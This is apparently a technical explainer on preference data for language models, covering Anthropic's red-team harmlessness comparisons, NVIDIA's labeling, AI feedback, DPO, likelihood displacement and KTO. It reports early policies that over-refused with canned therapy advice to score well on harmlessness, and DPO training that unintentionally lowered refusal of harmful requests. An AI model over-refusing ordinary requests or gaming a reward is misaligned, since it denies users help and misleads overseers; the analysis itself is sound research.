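For the harmlessness data, workers tried to get the model to behave badly, for example by helping to plan a bank robbery. They chose the *more harmful* of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer because the researchers wanted to see how far a person could push the model. In training, the other answer counted as the better one.

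This can turn harmful answers into positive examples. Suppose a worker asks for help with a robbery. One answer refuses, and the other suggests watching when the guards change shifts. The worker picks the second, so the refusal becomes the preferred answer in the data. The conversation continues from that advice, and the worker asks for more. Both new answers give some, one in detail and one vaguely. The worker picks the detailed answer, so the vague one becomes the preferred answer, although nobody would want the model to give it.

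According to Bai and colleagues, their models consequently never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like beyond the first turn. The models could learn from the data what not to do, but little about what to do instead. The researchers had wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they call a "hostage negotiator".

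Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies instead gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers think this happened because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score. To earn that score, a model only has to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The scores fit this explanation, since the policy's answers to harmful prompts scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its answers to ordinary prompts scored only about as well as typical answers.

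Some of the sample answers Anthropic printed still show the pattern. When asked how to poison a girlfriend, Anthropic's model replied that it was just an automated assistant and could not provide that information. LaMDA, a Google model trained on ratings of single answers, had replied to the same question, "Don't poison her. What's the problem?" LaMDA's answer is closer to what a hostage negotiator might say, though one pair of answers is weak evidence.

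Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The researchers also planned to have workers choose the best answer to a harmful request. They had tried a version of this early on, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding harmlessness, which led to errors in the data. Good examples of how to handle harmful requests were thus harder to collect than bad ones, a point Yao and colleagues later used to argue for unlearning.

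This is an early case of a model learning mainly what to avoid, though it isn't a controlled experiment. The researchers did not train a second model on data with the opposite rule, so they could not separate the effect of the rule from the fact that refusing is easy to learn. Every comparison also included a less harmful answer, sometimes a refusal that a developer would be happy with, whereas a forget set in unlearning has no better answer. Yao and colleagues count even nonsense as a success if it does no harm, so by their standard "I can't answer that" would be a good result. For Anthropic it was a failure, because the model also became less useful to people with innocent questions.

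Helpfulness comparisons could not have replaced the harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on helpfulness tends to give a higher score to the answer that complies with a harmful request. Larger reward models trained on a mixture did well on both.

### NVIDIA's specialists and filters

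NVIDIA bought its labels from two companies. Scale AI supplied labelers for general questions, science and code, and Translated supplied them for 13 languages other than English. Science labelers needed a relevant degree, and code labelers needed experience as software engineers. Of the general labelers, 57% were in the United States, while the largest shares of code labelers were in the United States, India and Egypt.

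These labelers read a conversation that had begun with a real user's prompt, rather than chatting with a model themselves. They then compared two possible answers to the conversation's last message, each from a different model. They could search the web to check facts but could not use a language model. They rated each pair from −3 (the first answer was much better) to 3 (the second was much better), with no option for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the rating. If any labeler found both answers invalid, NVIDIA dropped the comparison.

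Three to five people judged each comparison independently. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded the rest. If even those three differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the comparison as too subjective. Otherwise it took their average, rounded to a whole number. Three invented sets of ratings show how the rule works:

| All ratings | Ratings kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
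| 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 | 2, 2, 1 | The second answer is better (average 1.67, rounded to 2) |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | A tie (average 0.33, rounded to 0), which NVIDIA released but did not use to train reward models |
| 3, −1, −3 | None | Dropped |

The agreement figure of 0.89 is a form of Cohen's kappa weighted to count large disagreements much more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute the high value to both strict recruitment and the removal of outliers. With outliers removed, the two labelers who preferred the other answer in the first row above would not have lowered the figure at all. It is therefore a poor guide to how often two of these specialists would agree before filtering, and comparing it with Anthropic's 63% cannot show that NVIDIA's labelers were better.

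The filtered data trained good reward models, but they also learned the criteria NVIDIA gave labelers. NVIDIA told the people labeling code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons chose the right answer to just 54.8% of the coding questions in JudgeBench. That test scores only correctness, and guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions caused the low score. If so, the preferred answers were positive examples of readable code more than of correct code.

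The length bias that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 also reappeared. In one test, a reward model trained on NVIDIA's English comparisons picked a correct answer over a flawed one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed answer was longer. For a reward model trained on the other languages, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets of comparisons differed in vendor, language and source of prompts, so it is hard to say which of these explains the smaller drop.

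NVIDIA then used its English reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO to further train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta. The assistant's score on Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult prompts from real users, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. NVIDIA had trained the reward model on about 32,000 comparisons, and no one wrote new answers for the assistant to imitate.

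None of this taught the model when to refuse, because NVIDIA removed prompts and answers with harmful or illegal content, and labelers skipped any remaining requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Labelers could, however, mark answers that refused without good reason. The English reward model still scored 90.4% on the safety questions of another test, probably because NVIDIA built it on a Llama assistant that already had this ability.

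### What people's labels cost

Neither company published what its data cost. Anthropic aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage, and Translated's labelers earn at least the minimum wage where they live. Lambert gives figures for whole projects in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook that he updated in 2026. He puts the cost of using human data well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and a smaller contract at about $500,000. Such a contract might run for six weeks, with weekly batches of data. Buyers often discard much of the early batches while they and the vendor work out the instructions, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model.

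Prices for single labels are harder to find. *Ch12. Synthetic Data*, a set of study notes on the same textbook, gives 2022 prices of $5 to $50 for a written answer and $1 to $10 for a preference. These figures are secondhand and very rough, but they are compatible with Lambert's totals, since $500,000 would buy 50,000 to 500,000 preferences. At the same prices, 13,000 demonstrations, about as many as InstructGPT used, would cost $65,000 to $650,000. NVIDIA's 40,476 comparisons required at least 121,000 separate judgments, which would cost $121,000 to $1.2 million.

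These figures partly support Yao and colleagues' claim. Paying someone to write a good answer costs perhaps five times as much as paying them to choose between two, but a project needs many choices, so the total can be just as large. Each comparison also provides both a positive and a negative example for the same money. Anthropic paid people to provoke harmful answers much as it paid them to ask for help, so negative examples also cost money unless users report them or a program finds them.

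Paying professional writers does not always produce the answers people like best. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations in which the assistant gave excellent replies, but its workers preferred the trained model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to real tasks.

Cost is one reason so little of this data is public. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often forbid releasing what a customer makes with the data. As of 2026, he knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it. He names NVIDIA's series as the largest recent public source.

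Preference data also becomes less useful as models change. Preference training works best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies and mistakes. A developer who downloads Anthropic's comparisons gets people's opinions of what a 2022 model wrote. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly write that hiring labelers is too expensive for most researchers, and that a fixed public dataset cannot show what people think of a new model's answers.

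### Labels from a model

AI feedback replaces the human labeler with a language model. The best-known early example, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses 63,967 prompts from existing collections. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote one answer each. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4. GPT-4 then read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of each score and had to give reasons. A developer can turn such scores into comparisons by marking the highest-scoring answer as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

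No person wrote or labelled any of these answers. To check the labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random choices would agree a third of the time. GPT-4's choices matched a student's 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time. On these tasks, GPT-4's labels therefore predicted a student's judgment about as well as another student's did. GPT-4 did worse on mathematics, logic and code, where an expert's check of the correct answers matched the students' judgments more closely than GPT-4's labels did.

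In a second test, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four older datasets 66.8% of the time, and adding human comparisons raised this to 71.0%. Most of the gain came on datasets from the same sources as the added comparisons. On the one dataset that neither version had trained on, accuracy was 65.1% without the human comparisons and 65.2% with them, so the human labels seem to have taught the model the preferences of particular groups more than general ones.

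Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model then raised a 13-billion-parameter assistant's average win rate against two OpenAI models from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and was also the main source of the labels, which could have inflated the result. On a sample of the same comparisons, the trained assistant's average win rate was 64.3% with human judges and 67.3% with GPT-4, but on one of the three tests it was 46.3% with human judges and 61.0% with GPT-4.

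Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise tends to average out with more data, as it seems to have done in Anthropic's reward model, but bias remains because the same error recurs across labels. As an example of bias, Wang and colleagues say that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. They add that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict how a company uses GPT-4's labels.

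Developers can also produce comparisons from simple rules, without a judge. For a mathematics problem, they can mark a correct answer as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. For an instruction such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g, they can have a model write one poem with the instruction in its prompt and one without it, then mark the first as preferred. Some methods described by Jiang and colleagues always mark a human-written reference as preferred over the model's own answer, so developers can reuse existing demonstrations as comparisons.

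AI-generated data weakens the claim that positive examples are expensive. According to the study notes, an AI-generated item costs under a cent, and a capable model can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one. This includes answers to harmful requests, the case that matters most for the comparison with unlearning. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from late 2022, people write only a list of principles, which a model uses to revise its own answers and to choose the less harmful of two answers. A developer therefore no longer has to hire someone to write a polite refusal for every kind of request.

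The saving depends on a good enough model. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that AI-generated data worked in this kind of training only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Yao and colleagues wrote in the year GPT-4 was released, and their description of hired writers matches how OpenAI had made InstructGPT. The cheap labels also depend on earlier expensive ones, because GPT-4 itself had learned from human feedback. AI feedback also doesn't cover subjects that its designers leave out. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it may still produce toxic answers.

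### The place of human preferences in 2026

Lambert writes in his 2026 text that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He does describe how far AI has replaced people at each step.

Models have replaced human writers most in producing demonstrations. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, stronger models now write better answers than most people could at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Developers therefore now rarely need people to write the type of positive example that Yao and colleagues considered so expensive.

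The evidence is mixed on whether AI can replace humans in labeling preferences. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists even though they had the strongest models. This evidence is indirect because specialists also write prompts and test models, but companies presumably would not pay for work their own models could do equally well.

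When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, neither a person nor a reward model has to judge it. Human preferences matter more when no program can check the answer, such as whether a story is good. Even there, developers have begun to have a language model score answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. Manning's summary mentions creative writing and a model's personality among the uses.

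Another substitute is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, its teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The difference can take the place of the advantage in reinforcement learning:

advantage = ln π_teacher(token) − ln π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is about 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39 and training makes it less likely. Each token in an answer thus serves as a positive or negative example, without a human label or a reward model. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation.

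People still create most of the tests and reference answers used to check whether these methods have worked. Lambert says that, apart from preference labels, developers now pay for human data mainly to get prompts, which determine what a model trains on, and to cover tasks at the limit of what models can do.

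## Direct preference optimization: what the preferred and the rejected answer each contribute

The developers of InstructGPT used comparisons only to train the reward model in RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the two compared answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or new answers during training. Researchers can also study each answer's contribution more easily, because they can change one answer, keep the other and train again.

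### From the best policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the same one that applied to InstructGPT:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The three answers from that discussion, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, also show what β does. The factor in the table is exp(r/β):

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Factor if β = 1 | Best policy if β = 1 | Factor if β = 0.5 | Best policy if β = 0.5 |
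|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 7.4 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.34 | 54.6 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the products of probability and factor are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the new probabilities. Halving β squares every factor, which makes the third answer the most likely by a wide margin. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward, so training on demonstrations first still matters.

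DPO can train a model on answers it didn't write, since the pairs are fixed in advance, but it works best if the reference model assigns those answers a reasonably high probability. Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable reference model for Anthropic's dialogues, so they made one by training a base model to imitate the preferred answers. They then used the same answers in DPO as the preferred half of each pair.

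RLHF goes from a reward to a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backward, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a reward for every answer, based on how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The reward also includes the term β ln Z(x), where Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and is too large to compute for a real model. This term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain it.

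The table shows this for β = 1. The third answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.343, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 1.23. The first answer's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.279, which gives −0.77. The two logarithms differ by 2, as do the answers' rewards.

Substituting this difference into the loss for training a reward model, and putting the policy in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

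loss = −ln σ(β ln [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β ln [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The notation here omits the prompt x for brevity. A developer can minimize this loss with ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons, keeping only the policy and the frozen reference model in memory.

### What one training step does

For each pair, a DPO step changes the parameters in this direction:

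β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred)) · [∇ ln π(preferred) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

Here r̂ is the implied reward without the Z term. The brackets contain an ordinary training step on the preferred answer, as if it were a demonstration, and a gradient ascent step on the rejected answer, as in unlearning. The σ factor sets the strength of both. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical and all implied rewards are 0. It then rises toward 1 for pairs the policy ranks wrongly and falls toward 0 for pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

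The weight falls slowly as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a common value, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected answer's lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.47. For the weight to reach 0.05, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of about six trillion. Eventually, most of that growth has to come from lowering the rejected answer's probability, because the preferred answer's probability cannot rise above 1.

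The rejected answers helped in the first DPO experiments. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter summarization model to imitate only the preferred summaries, it did not improve significantly. DPO also used the rejected summaries, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose both start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the comparison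 does not determine which ones.

Razin and colleagues consider the effect benign if those other answers are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse or mean the opposite. They produced both kinds with a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and answers of one word. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

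| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

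Their explanation involves the vectors, or lists of numbers, with which a model represents words. An invented example with two numbers per word shows the idea. Let the first number measure how negative a word is and the second how plain it is, so that "Yes" is (−2, 1), "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (−1, 1), which means less negative and plainer. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves its internal state in this direction. Each word's score then changes according to how well the word fits the direction, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers:

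| Word | Fit with the direction | Probability before | Probability after a step of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (−2)(−1) + (1)(1) = 3 | 10% | 46% |
| No | (2)(−1) + (1)(1) = −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (3)(−1) + (0)(1) = −3 | 5% | 1% |

"No" is now even more likely relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen, but both words have become less likely, and nearly all the probability they lost has gone to "Yes". Real training also adjusts the vectors of the two words themselves, which pushes the probability of "No" up, so whether that probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger.

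For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict the fall from a similarity score. They add up the model's internal vectors at each token of the preferred answer to get h⁺, and do the same for the rejected answer to get h⁻:

similarity = h⁺ · h⁻ − h⁺ · h⁺

Each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the researchers trained models on batches of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, the preferred answers lost more probability in batches with higher scores. In the batches with the lowest scores, the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

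Razin and colleagues tried to train two assistants that already refused most harmful requests to refuse more of them. Each assistant wrote two answers to every harmful prompt. A judge model identified the refusals, which were preferred over other answers. If both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training.

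In most of these pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal acceptable to the developer, yet training still made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Training only on pairs of two refusals had the same effect, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented this. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer also prevented it, though refusal rates rose more with the filtered data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) similarly found that an imitation term largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred answers.

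Without such a remedy, the probability of preferred answers can keep falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked preferred summaries while training a Llama model with DPO. Of those that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.99% lost more in the second. With a modified loss designed to prevent this, the figure was 10.91%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) traces part of the problem to rejected answers that are already extremely unlikely. Lowering their probability further teaches the model little about the preference but can still harmfully shift probability among the remaining answers. Its method therefore reduces the downward pressure only on those extremely unlikely answers.

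A preferred answer can become less likely during part of DPO training and still end up more likely than it was at the start. In an experiment with a model that handles both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implied reward of preferred answers under DPO rose early in training and then declined to about 2, while that of rejected answers sank to −25. Implied rewards start at 0, so the preferred answers were still more likely than before training.

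Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign when developers use DPO for general instruction following, because DPO has worked well there. A request for a story has many good answers, so the probability that one loses may well go to another. Mathematics is riskier because only a few answers to a problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out.

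### How good each answer has to be

To measure the contribution of each half, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five answers to every prompt and had a reward model sort them from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations. These are its scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, after training on UltraFeedback prompts:

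| What varied | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | None | None | 12.7 |
| Rejected answer | Best | High | 33.6 |
| Rejected answer | Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Rejected answer | Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Both series | Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Preferred answer | High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Preferred answer | Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Preferred answer | Low | Worst | 25.8 |

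Changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred answer moved it by up to 10.7. In a further test, better preferred answers added 7 to 9 points when the quality gap within each pair stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred answers added only about 1 point.

Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that DPO training approaches. It uses the frequency of each answer among the preferred answers (π_w) and among the rejected ones (π_l), and assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent:

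π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

If β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the policy copies the preferred answers. To test a related prediction, the researchers kept the best answers as the preferred ones and had the model in training write the rejected ones. This scored 37.6, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation of the same preferred answers. Most of the benefit can therefore come from imitating the preferred answers when they are much better than the model's own.

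Even the weakest combination in the table, however, doubled the starting score, with preferred answers that ranked second to last. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a preferred answer can improve a model even if it is worse than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse still.

The first test of this used a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. But DPO training that preferred answers with three sections to answers with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Preferring two sections to three lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs in which both answers had three sections left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned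 the direction of the difference between the paired answers and gone far beyond the number of sections in either.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to general training. They used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had taken preferred answers from much larger models and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o judge answers. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of answers from two small Qwen models and, instead of using a judge, always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. The larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 57.5 across 11 tests, about the same as the model being trained (57.2). The smaller one averaged 45.8. DPO on these pairs raised the trained model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original, much more expensive data.

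This experiment counts against Yao and colleagues' description of RLHF's positive examples as helpful and often human-written. No person wrote or chose the preferred answers, and many were probably no better than the model's own. However, the prompts and the starting model came from an expensive project, and the model had already learned from strong demonstrations.

The quality of the preferred answers still mattered up to a point. In 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers grew, until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Preferred answers much worse than the model's own gave smaller gains, but once they were about as good, further improvements added little. Two combinations that paired answers from the largest, 72-billion-parameter model with answers from models nearly as good did harm. In those cases, both the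 preferred and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behavior, since even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model, but their score kept rising with the quality of the preferred answers. The disagreement may come from how each team varied quality. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to choose among answers, which could favor a style that also does well on AlpacaEval, whereas Geng and colleagues changed the size of the model that wrote the answers and averaged over many tests. The two teams' results agree more closely on imitation. Imitating the preferred answers helped when they were strong and did harm when they were weak, so any gain from pairs of weak answers has to come from the contrast between the answers in each pair.

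The source of the rejected answer can also matter. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write Amazon book reviews in the style of individual users. With DPO, the overlap between the model's words and the real review was 0.360 when the rejected examples were other users' real reviews, and 0.332 when a language model wrote them. Two other training methods in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern, so the result may not generalize.

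### Learning from single labels

DPO cannot use a lone thumbs-up or a reported answer, because every example needs a rival. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed this requirement. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r̂ now standing for ln(π/π_ref), the loss for one labeled answer is:

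- good answer: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r̂ − z₀))]
- bad answer: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r̂))]

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model overall, and it plays the role that the rival answer plays in DPO. If training makes a good answer more likely only by shifting the whole policy, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count.

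Ethayarajh and colleagues split UltraFeedback's comparisons into separate good and bad examples and used KTO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 40.0% after DPO on the original pairs. When KTO used only one answer from each pair, the model still solved 50.0%. But in the tests in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection* on two review-writing tasks, KTO and several other variants did not consistently beat DPO.

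In another experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples and kept all the bad ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did at least as well as one trained with DPO on all the data. They raised λ_D, the weight on each good example, to 13.33, so the remaining good examples together carried about a third more weight than all the bad ones. The experiment shows that a small number of good examples can be enough, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without them. For most tasks, they recommend giving good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones, though they suggest that the opposite may work better for preventing toxic output.

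KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles doubtful labels. DPO updates the policy most on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's updates are largest for answers near the reference point and shrink for answers far on either side of it, so an answer labeled "good" has little effect if the policy has come to give it a very low probability. This helps if a user pressed the wrong button, but does harm if the label was right and the answer was hard to learn.

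Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, went further and trained models with no positive labels at all. Their objective, which training maximizes, has a separate term for each kind of feedback:

α · average of ln π(good answers) − (1 − α) · average of ln π(bad answers) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Setting α to 1 uses only good answers, and setting it to 0 uses only bad ones. For bad answers, the target is the reference model with those answers removed. Suppose a user reports the first of the three answers in the earlier example, which have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing it leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The third answer had the highest reward, but it remains a third as likely as the second because the report doesn't indicate which of the other two is better. A positive label on the third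 answer would have raised its probability directly.

The KL term is needed because the log-probability of a bad answer can fall without limit, whereas imitating a good answer has a natural limit, since its probability cannot exceed 1. The KL penalty here is an average over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large if the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gives. In effect, the policy keeps imitating the reference model on everything except the bad answers. The reference model's answers act as positive examples that nobody had to label, and they are only as good as that model.

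In simulated control tasks, learning from bad actions alone worked only when the penalty weight β was above about 1, and without the penalty the policy could quickly collapse. Learning from good actions alone worked at every β tested. The same pattern appeared when Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model marked the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Either kind of label improved the model, but using both improved it faster. An answer was marked bad only because the reward model ranked it below others, and the reward model was trained on human comparisons, so the test still relied on preference data.

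Negative labels made a much larger difference in a robotics experiment, in which the researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects, many of them poor. They labeled the moves in 40,000 attempts as good or bad with a learned value function:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate all attempts | 24 |
| Imitate only the moves labeled good | 27 |
| Imitate all attempts and push down the bad moves | 77 |
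| Do all of these together | 93 |

The good moves were too few to learn from alone, and the full recordings mixed good and bad behavior, which the negative labels made it possible to distinguish. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the data to make the effect of these labels strong and expect that it may be weaker elsewhere. A developer with a capable language model and a list of reported answers is in a somewhat similar position. Some later unlearning methods keep only the part of DPO's loss that applies to the rejected answer.

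### When DPO and PPO agree

DPO and PPO-based RLHF share an objective, so in theory they have the same best policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach it if comparisons are unlimited and both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough to represent the right solution. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it avoids the reward model's errors. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and either method can do better if both are.

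An example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates a policy that falls short. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single adjustable number θ. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, so the policy cannot favor both over the third. It starts with all three equally likely:

| Comparisons | First answer (reward 1) | Second answer (reward 2) | Third answer (reward 0) | Average reward |
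|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 50 of first against third and 5 of each other pair | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |

In the last row, most comparisons favor the first answer over the third. DPO raises θ to fit them, which makes the second answer the least likely even though it is the best. A separate reward model could learn from the same comparisons that the second answer is best, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. The result of DPO can therefore depend on how often each pair appears in the data, even when every label is correct.

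Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has a further advantage when preference data is limited. A reward model only has to score finished answers, while a policy has to learn a more complicated function, which is how good the answer is likely to turn out from each token onward. In one task they constructed, where only k of d features affect people's preferences, the reward model's error shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks as d/n. In small experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences better than the rewards implied by a DPO policy, especially when comparisons were few.

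Results from larger models fit this account. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, PPO's summaries beat human-written ones at most 57% of the time, and DPO's did so 61% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success in an earlier sentiment test by Rafailov's team to a weak reward model. They also cite two 2024 comparisons, on Tülu 2 and Llama models, in which PPO did better when it had a good reward model or a perfect reward signal.

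Another advantage of PPO is that it trains on answers the current policy has just written, while DPO's pairs may come from quite different models. Developers can partly close this gap by adding the model's own new answers to the DPO data. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs that included such answers, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the preferred answers in the rest of the data were poorer, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

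## ChatGPT and Meta AI: training on the reactions of real users

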